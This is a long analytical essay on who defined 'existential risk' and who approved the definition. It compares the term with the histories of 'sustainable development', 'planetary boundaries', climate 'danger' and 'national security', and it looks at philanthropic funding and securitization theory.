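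Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in three treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing style consistent across the groups. Afterwards, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

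The existential headlines made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, they made participants rate AI as more capable of causing those harms too, by 0.18 points. Across the groups in the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

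In one contrary result, from the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance. That study included no Britons, so it wasn't an exact repeat, but the combined evidence gives little support to the idea that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms.

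The experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines. They can't show what happens after years of coverage, or how a minister divides a fixed budget, where more money for one risk leaves less for others even if people worry more about all of them. The headlines also described dangers without defining humanity's potential. Hoes was suitably cautious about the finding in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

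Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organizations, report that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, a group seeking public attention would do better to talk about something other than extinction. Elite attention may work differently, since a few officials and donors can give a subject money and staff without much public interest.

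In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and it continued to study how people might lose control of advanced AI.

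This gives the critics only limited support. An institute that studied a possible existential risk gave up work on one present harm, but its new name came with more emphasis on two others, fraud and child abuse. Ministers also announced the name and the priorities together, so the case can't show that the name caused the change. They may have decided what they wanted the institute to do and then chosen a word to match, much as donors may have done with "existential risk".

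### Is the real complaint about donors?

Much of the critics' complaint is about philanthropic power. Even if everyone on Earth approved a definition of existential risk, Coefficient Giving's staff and donors could still decide by themselves how to spend $1 billion on AI safety. If an elected council distributed the money instead, and voters could replace its members, the critics would probably find that more democratic, even if Bostrom's definition stayed in use without anyone having authorized it.

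Political theorists have made similar complaints about philanthropy in general. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich argues that large foundations exercise power with little accountability, and that the public pays part of the cost through tax relief. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that even beneficial gifts can undermine equality, because they let donors decide matters that citizens should decide together and can leave recipients subordinate. Both arguments apply however a foundation defines its cause.

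Coefficient Giving's recent reforms illustrate the concern. To work faster, the organization now requires only one person besides the main investigator to actively approve a typical grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Speed is useful if the danger is close, but it leaves little time for outsiders to object.

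Reich also sees a proper role for foundations because he thinks they can experiment and plan over longer periods than governments and companies, which have to satisfy voters and customers. He was on GiveWell's board in 2014, and Berger's post cited his argument as a reason for philanthropists to work on catastrophic risks. Berger now goes further and says that philanthropy is exactly for "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but neither majority support nor a market.

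Dependence on a few donors can also discourage dissent. Cremer and Kemp wrote that senior scholars had privately warned them that criticizing central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. They did not know whether the fear was justified, but thought it harmful either way. The grantmakers who welcomed their criticism may have been sincere, but fear can silence people even when no one would punish them. Bachrach and Baratz's professor stays silent because of how he expects the dean to react, whatever the dean would actually have done. A donor's assurance may help, but a record of grants to critics would be more convincing. Cremer published her criticism even though she worked at an institute that Open Philanthropy supported, so dissent was possible, though it may still have been risky.

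Readers of the forum post objected that democratic grant-making would exclude neglected causes. A donor who makes risky bets expects most to fail and hopes that a few will succeed spectacularly, but a committee that needs broad agreement tends to prefer safer projects. One reader predicted that a global citizens' assembly would cut spending on AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. The early history of AI safety gives the objection some support. In 2014, even most AI researchers did not see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, so specialists might have voted against funding the cause, and the public might have been even more likely to do so.

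But that history comes largely from the funder, and people remember the unpopular bets that succeeded more readily than those that failed. The objection also applies only if the public controls most of the money. If a government or foundation let an assembly distribute a tenth of its budget, specialists could still make unusual bets with the rest. Cremer and Kemp also did not ask for citizens to vote on every grant.

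Another reader asked whether the critics would also call independent central banks illegitimate, since voters don't set interest rates. A legislature usually creates the bank, gives it an aim such as stable prices and can change that aim, whereas Coefficient Giving's donors chose their own. The comparison supports leaving individual grants to specialists, but not letting donors alone choose the purpose.

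One participant proposed an experiment in which Open Philanthropy would convene a citizens' assembly, have its own researchers advise the members, and see whether the assembly would divide the existential risk budget differently. A critic thought this would waste money that could do more good elsewhere. A different division wouldn't by itself show who was right, because the members and Open Philanthropy might disagree about the dangers or about what was worth protecting. The organizers would have to ask the members for their reasons.

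## How was "sustainability" defined, and who approved the definition?

In the 1980s, governments asked for a report on how to meet people's needs without ruining the environment for later generations. The commissioners held public hearings before writing the report, in which they defined "sustainable development". Like "existential risk", this is a thick concept, because nobody can apply it without some view of what future people should inherit. Experts were also using both terms before most people had heard of them. But "sustainable development" then went through something close to an official process, so we can see the benefits and drawbacks of approving a definition.

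### Where did the term come from?

According to the STEPS Centre's *The World Conservation Strategy*, the concept of sustainability is said to have first appeared in the *World conservation strategy* (1980) of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). IUCN then had about 450 members, including more than 50 national governments and nearly 300 private organizations. The UN Environment Programme and the World Wildlife Fund paid for the work.

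In *The World's Conservation Strategy*, IUCN's director-general, Lee Talbot, described how his staff wrote the strategy. They sent four official drafts to all the members and to nearly a thousand scientists and other advisers. The first draft was essentially a textbook on wildlife conservation, because many conservationists still regarded economic development as the enemy. The final version linked conservation and development, because unsound development destroys the land it depends on, and people with no other way to survive will strip the land for fuel and grazing. Talbot was praising his own organization's work, but such a large change suggests that the comments mattered, although they came from experts and officials rather than from the people who relied on the land for fuel.

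The UN General Assembly unanimously welcomed the project in December 1979, about three months before the launch. So governments praised the collaboration before its final text was public.

Talbot defined conservation as guiding human use of the biosphere so that it gives present generations the greatest sustainable benefit while keeping its potential to meet the "needs and aspirations of future generations". Seven years later, a UN commission defined sustainable development in much the same terms. Experts had worked out the main idea before the commission held any public hearings.

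### Who chose the commissioners?

The UN General Assembly adopted *Process of preparation of the Environmental Perspective to the Year 2000* without a vote in December 1983. In it, the Assembly called for a special commission to propose strategies for "achieving sustainable development", but didn't define the phrase. It asked the Secretary-General to appoint a chair and vice-chair after consulting governments, and left those two to select the other members. At least half the members were to come from developing countries, and the commission's report would not bind any government.

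The Secretary-General chose Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, and Mansour Khalid, a former foreign minister of Sudan. *Our Common Future* (World Commission on Environment and Development, 1987) lists 23 commissioners, including a Mexican sociologist who left in 1986. Thirteen came from developing countries, one from the United States and none from Britain. By contrast, authors in those two countries produce most of the research on existential risk.

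In other respects, the group was narrow. Most members were ministers, ambassadors, senior officials or leading scientists, one was president of the International Court of Justice, and only three were women. Random selection from the world's population would never have produced this group, so it fits that part of Landemore's description of an elite as well as the Oxford philosophers do. The members served as individuals and took no instructions from their governments. Their claim to speak for anyone rested on a short chain of appointments that began with the Assembly.

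The governments of eight rich countries helped create the Commission and provided its first funds. Other governments, including those of Cameroon and Chile, contributed later, as did the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The complaint about philanthropic power therefore applies here to some extent, but less than it does to existential risk research, because most of these donors were governments.

### Whom did the commissioners hear?

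Between March 1985 and February 1987, the commissioners travelled to Indonesia, Norway, Brazil, Canada, Zimbabwe, Kenya, the Soviet Union and Japan. They held public hearings on five continents, where hundreds of people and organizations testified. They also received more than 800 written submissions, totalling over 10,000 pages.

Some speakers challenged the premises of the inquiry. In São Paulo, one told the Commission that it talked "too much about survival" and too little about life. The speaker said some Amazonian peoples still lived and did not want to sink to mere survival. A critic could make a similar objection to a definition of existential risk that covers only extinction. In Nairobi, another speaker blamed Africa's growing deserts and hunger on its rulers' policies, not on a lack of resources, and asked the commissioners not to overlook human rights.

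In May 1986, a group of American environmental, development and population organizations told a hearing in Ottawa that agreeing on a definition of "sustainable development" remained a challenge for everyone involved.

The commissioners printed these remarks in boxes throughout their report and warned that they did not necessarily reflect their own views. They consulted the public but did not ask it to approve the definition. Their account of their work describes testimony and advice, but no occasion when the public could amend a draft. IUCN's members and advisers had been able to comment on four drafts of the earlier strategy. The hearings reached a much wider range of people but gave them less chance to change the wording.

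We can't tell how much the hearings influenced the definition. The commissioners gave "overriding priority" to the essential needs of the world's poor, which may reflect what they heard in Brazil and Kenya. But most of the commissioners came from developing countries and may have insisted on that priority anyway.

### What did the General Assembly approve?

The Commission defined sustainable development as development that meets today's needs without "compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". It added that technology and social organization limit how far the environment can meet those needs. The commissioners expected interpretations to vary and left each country to work out its own policies within a shared basic concept.

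*Our Common Future* defines sustainable development in more than one way. An earlier chapter refers to "needs and aspirations" instead of needs alone. The difference can matter a great deal, because a family may aspire to a second car without needing one, and the planet may be able to meet everyone's needs but not their aspirations.

In December 1987, the UN General Assembly used the narrower wording in *Report of the World Commission on Environment and Development* (1987), and wrote that sustainable development should become "a central guiding principle" for the UN, governments and private institutions. The definition is in the preamble, not in the numbered decisions, where the Assembly welcomed the Commission's report and invited governments to take account of it. No country could therefore break a rule by using the term differently.

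Since 1983, the UN General Assembly had planned to give a second document more formal approval by adopting it. Governments would prepare this "environmental perspective" through the UN Environment Programme, drawing on the Commission's report. The Assembly dealt with it on the same day, in a separate resolution, *Environmental Perspective to the Year 2000 and Beyond* (1987).

Of the four meanings of "authorization", the Assembly's resolution comes closest to adoption by a representative body, but in a weak form. The Assembly gives each state an equal say regardless of population, so India, with about 800 million inhabitants, counted for as much as Iceland, with a quarter of a million. Many member governments, including the Soviet Union's, had never faced a free election. The Assembly also adopted the resolution without a vote, so there is no count of the governments that had doubts. The Brundtland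 definition therefore never had full democratic authorization.

Still, the endorsement had consequences that a scholar's definition could not. The Assembly called on all governments to ensure that their economic agencies' policies and budgets encouraged sustainable development. It also told UN bodies to review their programmes and asked for progress reports by 1989. A citizen could now criticize a government for neglecting an aim that its diplomats had accepted. Nobody can hold a government to Bostrom's definition in that way, because no government has accepted it.

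### Was the definition too vague?

The Open University's *Sustainable development* calls the definition hard to disagree with but open to many interpretations. The National Academies note that the term acquired "diverse and evolving meanings" as interest in it grew.

Sharachchandra Lélé had made the complaint more sharply in a 1991 article in *World Development*. He thought the concept's breadth gave it political strength but hid serious confusion, particularly about whether economic growth was part of the solution. He argued that supporters would have to give up some of this convenient vagueness if they wanted the idea to bring fundamental change.

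The Commission's treatment of fossil fuels illustrates his worry. The commissioners allowed a country to run down its oil, provided that acceptable substitutes became available before the oil ran out. Suppose a country pumps its entire forty-year supply and spends the money on schools and solar power. One economist calls this sustainable, because the next generation can meet its needs in other ways. Another disagrees, because that generation inherits a warmer climate and has lost an option it might have wanted. Both can quote the definition accurately, and the Assembly's endorsement doesn't help anyone choose between them.

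The political theorist Michael Jacobs replied to this kind of complaint in a 1999 essay, "Sustainable Development as a Contested Concept". He thought it was a mistake to look for a single precise definition, because political concepts such as democracy, social justice and sustainable development have two levels of meaning. The first is a core that people share, usually short and vague. For sustainable development, it includes protecting the environment, concern for future generations, and fairness. At the second level, people disagree about what the core requires in practice, such as how much environmental protection is enough and who should take part in decisions.

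The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of "essentially contested" concepts, such as democracy, in 1956. Two people who disagree about whether a country is democratic each claim to have the better understanding of an ideal they both accept. The word "bank" is merely ambiguous, so someone who uses it for a riverside has nothing to argue about with someone who uses it for a place to keep money.

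Jacobs explains why a vague definition can still be useful. If villagers will lose their fields to a dam, they can ask the government how the project meets the needs of the poor, and ministers who have endorsed sustainable development can't dismiss the question as irrelevant. The definition's shared core gives both sides common terms for the argument, but the ministers decide whether to build the dam and can act on their own interpretation. Lélé's demand for precision is therefore more convincing when an agency uses the term to choose between projects than when governments use it to state a common aim.

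Governments with very different economies could all endorse the definition because it did not specify how much rich countries should consume or how fast poor countries should grow. A more exact definition would have done more to settle disputes over consumption and growth, but it would probably have had less support.

### Planetary boundaries

In September 2009, the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and 28 co-authors named nine processes, including climate, biodiversity and freshwater use, that keep the planet in a condition that suits human societies. They proposed numerical limits for seven of them, though no government had asked them to. They wrote that humanity would have a "safe operating space" within these "planetary boundaries".

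In *Planetary Boundaries and Big Tent Science*, Eric Paglia and Sverker Sörlin reconstruct how the limits were chosen, partly from the emails of Sörlin, a co-author of the planetary boundaries paper. Rockström, Sörlin and Åsa Persson of the Stockholm Environment Institute held a planning session in March 2008 and decided to seek agreement on about ten limits in "absolute terms". Seven people refined the list over three days in May, and a larger group of scientists joined them in June at a conference in the Swedish village of Tällberg. An early list included fisheries, which later stopped being a separate item. The organizers had planned to discuss the ethics of setting limits, but ethical questions largely dropped out as they concentrated on the numbers and on publishing in a prominent journal.

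Pickering and Persson (2019), in *Democratising planetary boundaries*, explain where value judgments enter. The temperatures at which ice sheets melt don't depend on anyone's values, but researchers have to choose which processes to include, which quantity to measure for each, and what baseline to use. Rockström's group chose the conditions of the Holocene, about the past 11,700 years, because those are the only conditions known to have supported large, complex societies. That choice is cautious and reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the data alone.

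Researchers must also decide how much risk is tolerable. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a catastrophic melting of the ice sheets is 5 percent at 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, 20 percent at 450 and 50 percent at 550 (these numbers are invented). Someone who will accept a 10 percent chance has to stop at 350, while someone who will accept 25 percent can go to 450. More research could correct the percentages, but it couldn't show which person is right. The choice of limit also affects countries differently. Poor countries suffer more from extra warming, and may also lose more if a strict limit slows their growth.

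In 2011, Rockström and two colleagues acknowledged that the position of a boundary is "a normative judgment, informed by science". But they also called the boundaries non-negotiable and imagined an institution above national governments that would act as a "global referee". The Breakthrough Institute's *Planetary Boundaries as Power Grab* objects that experts were using supposedly hard limits to take over questions that people ought to argue about. Publishing limits is not a seizure of power, since governments can ignore them, but governments could not have ignored the referee in the same way.

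Governments more or less ignored planetary boundaries. According to Pickering and Persson, the boundaries appeared in several drafts of UN decisions on sustainable development, but negotiators left them out of the final document of the Rio+20 summit in 2012 and out of the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015. One objection was that "boundaries" implied limits on the growth of developing countries. Governments have accepted targets for global temperature and for repairing the ozone layer, but they wanted to negotiate the targets themselves.

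The refusal left the term without official standing but didn't stop anyone from using it. Paglia and Sörlin report that the 2009 article in *Nature* has been cited nearly 20,000 times. We can therefore learn very little from citations about whether the world's governments, let alone its people, would endorse a definition.

### Who should set the limits?

Pickering and Persson propose dividing the work. (Persson also attended the 2008 planning session.) They compare scientists who propose a boundary to people who put up a warning sign upstream of a hidden waterfall. The sign does more than a map because it tells travellers what to avoid. But travellers may still go on, and they can ask why the sign stands where it does. Scientists may therefore recommend a limit, provided they state openly how much risk they consider acceptable and why.

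Politicians and citizens would then negotiate "planetary targets", which could be stricter or looser than the boundaries. Negotiators have to weigh the cost of action and other priorities, such as schools and peace, which scientists needn't consider. The model comes from air pollution control, where experts estimate the "critical load" an ecosystem can bear and governments agree on a "target load". Everyone can see how far the two differ, and scientists don't have to adjust their warnings to what they think ministers will accept.

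Pickering and Persson also want citizens to discuss the boundaries, not just the targets. Otherwise, scientists would choose the nine processes and everyone else could only debate the numbers. Cremer and Kemp's proposal for citizens' assemblies has a similar weakness. Under Pickering and Persson's scheme, citizens could question how cautious the experts had been, and experts could revise a boundary in response. Governments would still make the final decision on targets, and the scheme wouldn't oblige them to follow a boundary that citizens support.

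### What counts as "dangerous" climate change?

In the 1992 UN climate convention, by contrast, governments adopted a value-laden word before anyone had settled its meaning. They agreed to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but did not define "dangerous".

In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, declined to decide what counts as dangerous climate change. It concluded that science can provide evidence, but that the decision is a value judgment to be made through social and political processes. Pickering and Persson quote a 2013 IPCC report, which concluded that nobody could define a single critical threshold "without value judgments".

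In June 2008, more than 150 scientists, politicians and activists signed a newspaper advertisement urging governments to bring carbon dioxide back below 350 parts per million. The concentration was then 385, and the signatories acknowledged that the scientific consensus on the safe limit had until recently been 450. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, had taken a different view before his death the previous winter. In an article published just afterwards, he and the diplomat Bo Kjellén argued that science could not identify an exact point beyond which humanity would be unable to manage climate change, according to Paglia and Sörlin.

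Governments finally put temperature goals into a treaty with the Paris Agreement of 2015, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. The figures were a political compromise based on the evidence, what rich and poor countries would accept, and what the public could easily understand.

This gave the limits a standing that the 350 advertisement could not have had. But the procedure took 23 years, during which atmospheric carbon dioxide rose from about 356 to about 400 parts per million. Taking that long is a kind of decision, because the risk grows while people discuss how to define it.

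### Does the comparison with existential risk hold?

The table sets Bostrom's definition beside the three environmental cases.

| | Mandate | Who could comment | What states did | Room for rival readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development (1987) | From the General Assembly | The public, at hearings on five continents | Endorsed it without making it binding | Wide, by design |
| Planetary boundaries (2009) | None | Scientists, at workshops | Left the term out of two major agreements | Narrow, because the authors set the numbers |
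| "Dangerous" climate interference (1992) | States negotiated it themselves | Scientists, through the IPCC, and campaigners | Adopted the word, then chose limits | Wide until 2015 |
| Existential risk (Bostrom, 2013) | None | Other scholars, in print | Have used the term without adopting his definition | Wide in the definition, narrow in the typology |

Bostrom's lack of a mandate has a precedent. IUCN's experts worked out most of the idea of sustainable development before the Assembly commissioned anyone to define it. If governments had forbidden experts to use the term until someone authorized it, Brundtland's commissioners would have had much less to work with. This supports the defenders' view that scholars can propose a concept first and the public can decide later whether to make it official.

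"Existential risk" may now be roughly where "sustainable development" was in 1983. In September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, which mentions "rising catastrophic and existential risks" but defines neither term. For sustainable development, the next steps were a commission and public hearings. Sundaram and Mani's review for the UN surveyed research but gave people in São Paulo or Nairobi no chance to object to the premises.

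The comparison between sustainability and existential risk is weaker when countries interpret the terms differently. Brundtland's commissioners could let each country interpret sustainability in its own way, because a country that managed its soil badly would harm mainly itself, though climate change was already an exception. Countries can also share a vague definition of existential risk and argue about its meaning, as Jacobs would expect, but a government that takes a relaxed view of engineered viruses puts everyone at risk.

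Pickering and Persson's division of labour also depends on a shared scale, which most definitions of existential risk lack. A boundary and a target for carbon dioxide are both in parts per million, so anyone can compare them. Under the extinction-only definition, experts could similarly warn that no activity should carry more than, say, a one in a million chance per year of killing everyone, and governments could set a stricter or looser limit. There is no such scale for humanity's potential, so two governments might both promise to keep the risk of losing it below 1 percent and mean different things.

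Approval might also fail to settle the question that troubles the critics most. If the General Assembly tried to define existential risk, it would probably agree on extinction and the permanent collapse of civilization, and use vague wording to avoid a dispute over technological maturity. The critics would have kept Bostrom's typology out of the official text, but a ministry could still read it into a phrase like "humanity's long-term potential".

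Bostrom's typology counts the billion years of fair, stable life as an existential catastrophe, but that future would satisfy the Brundtland definition, which governments did endorse, if everyone could meet their needs and each generation left the next able to do the same. Someone who preferred the wording about "needs and aspirations" could object that people might aspire to more. No diplomat in 1987 was thinking about a billion years, so the Assembly's endorsement wasn't a rejection of Bostrom's view. But a government that wanted to adopt his typology now would have to explain why a future that fits an aim it has already endorsed counts as a catastrophe.

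## How was "security" defined, and who approved the definition?

In the National Security Act of 1947, the US Congress created the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency but did not define "national security". Politicians, business lobbyists and scholars had by then been competing over the phrase for about a decade. By contrast, when governments endorsed "sustainable development" in 1987, they agreed on a definition but gave nobody new powers to enforce it.

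### A seminar in Princeton

Before the 1940s, American officials usually spoke of "national defense", which referred only to war. The historian Dexter Fergie's *How 'National Security' Took Over America* (Defense One, 2019) cites another historian, Andrew Preston, who found that sitting presidents publicly mentioned "national security" only four times between 1918 and 1931. Fergie traces much of the change to Edward Mead Earle, a historian at the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research centre in Princeton.

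Earle was one of the first to build a full theory around the phrase "national security", though he did not coin it. In a 1940 speech in New York, he said that "defense" was misleading because it implied "waiting until the enemy is at one's gates". Air power and totalitarian governments gave the attacker the advantage, so he suggested "security" as a better word. A month later, President Franklin Roosevelt described his radio address as "a talk on national security".

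For Earle, security meant preventing trouble as well as fighting it off, so it included trade, industry and distant conflicts. Bostrom similarly argued in 2002 that humanity couldn't learn to handle existential risks by trial and error.

Earle developed his ideas in a seminar he started in the autumn of 1939. Memoranda from the Institute for Advanced Study (1948) list 27 members up to the academic year 1941–42, including Earle and one woman. They usually met for two hours a week. Among other subjects, they discussed the meaning of terms such as "security" and "defense", which they thought people often used imprecisely.

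The historian David Ekbladh brought the seminar back to scholars' attention in a 2011 article, "Present at the Creation". When a reviewer challenged the article, Ekbladh explained in *Author's Response to H-Diplo* (2012) that the Carnegie Corporation of New York had made its seminar grants directly to the Institute. Carnegie or the Rockefeller Foundation also paid for many of the visiting scholars. Earle stated openly in his memos and grant proposals that he aimed to influence government policy.

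According to Penn Libraries, Earle was an analyst for the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, in 1941 and 1942, and then advised the commander of the Army Air Forces until 1945. Many members of his seminar also took government or military posts.

Existential risk research also began with a small group at elite institutions who relied heavily on private money. It has since grown much larger, and Cremer and Kemp wrote in 2021 that its institutions had received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. But Earle's group had closer ties to government. Most existential risk scholars have advised governments from outside, although Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington.

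### Did Earle's group define "national security"?

Roosevelt was using the phrase "national security" before Earle's seminar first met. According to a review of Preston's book *Total Defense* in the Claremont Review of Books, Preston found that Roosevelt used it nearly as often between 1937 and 1941 as all earlier presidents combined. The Hoover Institution's 2026 notice of a talk by Preston traces the concept to a White House campaign in response to fascism. The political scientist Robert Vitalis, a critic of Ekbladh, pointed out that many scholars from other institutions went to work in wartime Washington.

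Ekbladh agrees that Earle was not the only cause. He argues that Earle mattered because he built a field and trained people for it, rather than because he wrote a great book. This claim is more modest and more plausible than crediting Earle with the idea itself. Roosevelt could popularize a phrase in a radio talk, but he needed trained people to turn it into plans.

*How to Tell a National Security Story* (Case, 2025), a review of two histories of the term, summarizes Peter Roady's argument that Roosevelt's idea of security at first also included protection from poverty. The National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby that wanted limited government, fought this idea with booklets, radio broadcasts and its own opinion polls. Roady argues that "national security" had narrowed to military and foreign affairs by the end of Harry Truman's presidency. Case notes that Roady leaves unclear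 how much the manufacturers influenced Congress. Preston thinks social and national security developed together, as two kinds of insurance.

The meaning of "national security" therefore came out of a public struggle that involved an elected president. That gave it a stronger democratic basis than Bostrom's definition has, but voters never chose between the competing meanings, and some people had little chance to take part in the struggle.

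Vitalis describes one exclusion in *The Philanthropy of Masters*, a chapter of his 2015 book *White World Order, Black Power Politics*. In April 1941, Raymond Leslie Buell, a scholar of international relations, asked Earle to invite Black colleagues from Howard University, including Ralph Bunche, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, to a conference on the future of the Atlantic region. Earle answered that omitting them was "outrageous," but that the planning meeting had unfortunately taken place the day before. In fact, other organizers had already suggested Bunche, but opponents had blocked the idea. One organizer had also wanted to discuss colonial rule, but the group narrowed the conference to the North Atlantic.

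Vitalis found that no African American scholar was invited to join the private postwar planning projects at Princeton, Carnegie or the Council on Foreign Relations. Experts on colonialism might well have asked the planners whose security they meant.

### What did Congress approve?

Earle separated scholarship from policy much as Bostrom's defenders do. In a memorandum of October 1940, he wrote that making policy was a job for the executive and the legislature, while scholars should "make the facts available" and educate people who understood military affairs. Yet Earle's circle also recommended policies. His files at the Institute for Advanced Study contain a memorandum on how the United States could give Britain more help, whose author suggested discussing the subject under the heading of Germany's defeat as an aim of American policy.

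A representative body can adopt a term without settling its meaning, as Congress did in the National Security Act of 1947. Congress had the legal authority to create the new agencies, though most Black citizens in the South still could not vote for its members. It left presidents and officials to decide what national security required.

In a 1952 article, "'National Security' as an Ambiguous Symbol", the Yale political scientist Arnold Wolfers warned that phrases like "national security" might let people give any policy they liked "an attractive and possibly deceptive name". He defined objective security as the absence of threats to values a country already has, and subjective security as the absence of fear that those values will be attacked. A country can have either kind of security without the other.

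Wolfers also pointed out that a country can have more or less security, and has to give up other things to get more. Suppose a new fleet of bombers would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 3 percent to 2 percent, but would cost as much as 5,000 schools. A minister who says that national security "requires" the bombers has decided that the extra safety is worth more than the schools. Wolfers wanted people who invoked national security to say which values they were protecting, how much protection they wanted and what they would give up for it.

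The term "national security" spread to trade policy. Fergie notes that Congress did not mention defense in the 283 pages of the Smoot-Hawley tariff law, which it passed during the Depression to protect American businesses from imports. But in 2018, the Trump administration called Canada a national security threat because of its steel exports.

Officials have a reason to stretch the term. According to the University of Utah's *National security and how it got that way*, Roady saw while working at the Defense Department that calling something a matter of national security automatically made it seem more important and more likely to get money. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books adds that people then tend to debate tactics instead of aims, because they assume the country's survival is somehow at stake.

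### How does an issue become a matter of security?

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security, a process they called securitization. A "securitizing actor", usually a political leader or an official, declares that something valuable, the "referent object", faces an "existential threat" and that saving it requires measures outside the normal rules. This declaration is only a "securitizing move". Securitization succeeds if the relevant audience accepts the declaration.

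A president might say, for example, that foreign hackers are about to destroy the country's power grid, and that the police must read private messages without a warrant to stop them. The president is the securitizing actor and the country is the referent object. Whether the move succeeds depends on whether legislators and the public accept that the danger justifies setting aside the usual rules, not on whether the hackers could really have destroyed the grid.

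Speakers don't always have to argue the case each time. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde note that in the Netherlands, mentioning the dikes already implies a question of survival that deserves priority. Generally, though, a speaker needs some authority and a threat that the audience finds believable. The three scholars thought ordinary politics was usually better than securitization, because emergency rules give people less chance to object.

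A definition of existential risk supplies two parts of a possible securitizing move, because it identifies humanity's survival or potential as the referent object and specifies what would count as its loss. It is not itself such a move, since Greaves can define an existential catastrophe without saying that one is coming or that anyone should suspend the law. To complete the move, an official who wants emergency measures has to add only that the danger is real and that normal politics is too slow.

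Audience acceptance explains how a security claim becomes powerful, but it is not democratic authorization. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required that an audience accept the claim, but not that the audience include everyone affected. A few generals or ministers may be enough. A frightened public may also accept a false warning.

### Are security analysts observers or advocates?

In October 1940, Earle asked whether scholars could study preparations for war and remain objective. He saw no conflict between scientific inquiry and serving "the cause of the nation and of democracy". Nearly sixty years later, the Swedish political scientist Johan Eriksson was less sure that scholars could do both.

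In "Observers or Advocates?" (*Cooperation and Conflict*, 1999), Eriksson criticized Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde for dividing security into military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors. He argued that scholars who write about "environmental security" help turn the environment into a security issue, and that they therefore act politically even if they claim only to observe how politicians use the word "security".

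Wæver replied that the sectors were meant to help researchers decide where to look, not to determine what was dangerous. A scholar can study how politicians came to describe migration as a threat without believing that it is one. Wæver did not claim to be apolitical, however. He wanted people to use his theory to ask scholars, officials and activists, "why do you call this a security issue?"

In his reply, "Issues, Not Labels, Please!", Kjell Goldmann asked scholars to concentrate on the problems themselves. Michael Williams, the third respondent, defended what critical studies of security practices could contribute. Eriksson answered all three in the same issue of the journal.

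Wæver's defence works for a historian who studies why people began calling artificial intelligence an existential risk, but not for Bostrom, who defined "existential risk" and listed the dangers. By Eriksson's standard, Bostrom is an advocate, and he makes little effort to hide it, but being an advocate gives him no more power to give orders than an observer has.

Goldmann's advice would save scholars many arguments about words, and would often be enough when they discuss how to detect a new virus. It is less helpful when they advise officials like those Roady worked with, who may give the same problem more money after somebody relabels it. In that case, Wæver's question is worth asking even if everyone agrees about the virus.

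### What happened to "human security"?

A few years before that exchange, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had tried to make security policy protect individual people instead of states. In its *Human Development Report 1994*, a team led by the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq introduced "human security", which combined freedom from fear with freedom from want. They listed seven kinds: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political.

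The team wrote that most people's feelings of insecurity come more from worries about daily life than from "the dread of a cataclysmic world event". Someone who agrees might still want to prevent human extinction, but would object if "security" came to mean mainly preventing it.

The UNDP team hoped that governments would endorse human security at the 1995 UN social summit in Copenhagen. Many developing countries feared that powerful states would use the concept as an excuse to interfere in their affairs, and governments left the term out of the summit's declaration. Supporters of human security were also divided. Canada and Norway concentrated on protecting people from violence, while Japan also emphasized poverty and development.

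The fear of interference grew in 2001, when a commission sponsored by Canada proposed the "responsibility to protect". Under this principle, if a government failed to protect its people from mass killing, other countries could intervene, using force as a last resort. World leaders accepted a limited version at a UN summit in 2005. In a separate paragraph of the summit agreement, they promised to discuss and define human security in the General Assembly.

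After several years of debates and reports, the Assembly adopted a "common understanding" of human security without a vote in September 2012. Governments kept the combination of freedom from fear and freedom from want, and agreed that people have a right to live in dignity. But they made several additions to calm the earlier fears:

- Human security is distinct from the responsibility to protect.
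- It does not involve the threat or use of force, or other coercive measures.
- It does not replace the security of states.
- Governments keep the main responsibility for their citizens' survival, livelihood and dignity.
- Anyone who applies it must respect state sovereignty.

In 1994, ul Haq's team counted torture by the state among the threats to personal security. Under the text agreed eighteen years later, in 2012, a person whose government tortures its citizens must look mainly to that same government for protection. The ban on coercion may have saved other people from a badly judged invasion, but it also suited repressive rulers.

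Those rulers helped approve the text. If the Assembly defined existential risk, a government with nuclear weapons could similarly insist that the definition not limit its arsenal.

UNDP did not need the General Assembly's permission to publish its definition of security in 1994. If it had, governments would probably have removed the references to repression before anyone else could discuss them. Instead, the original version remained available to people who thought the official one was too weak.

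### Could existential risk justify emergency powers?

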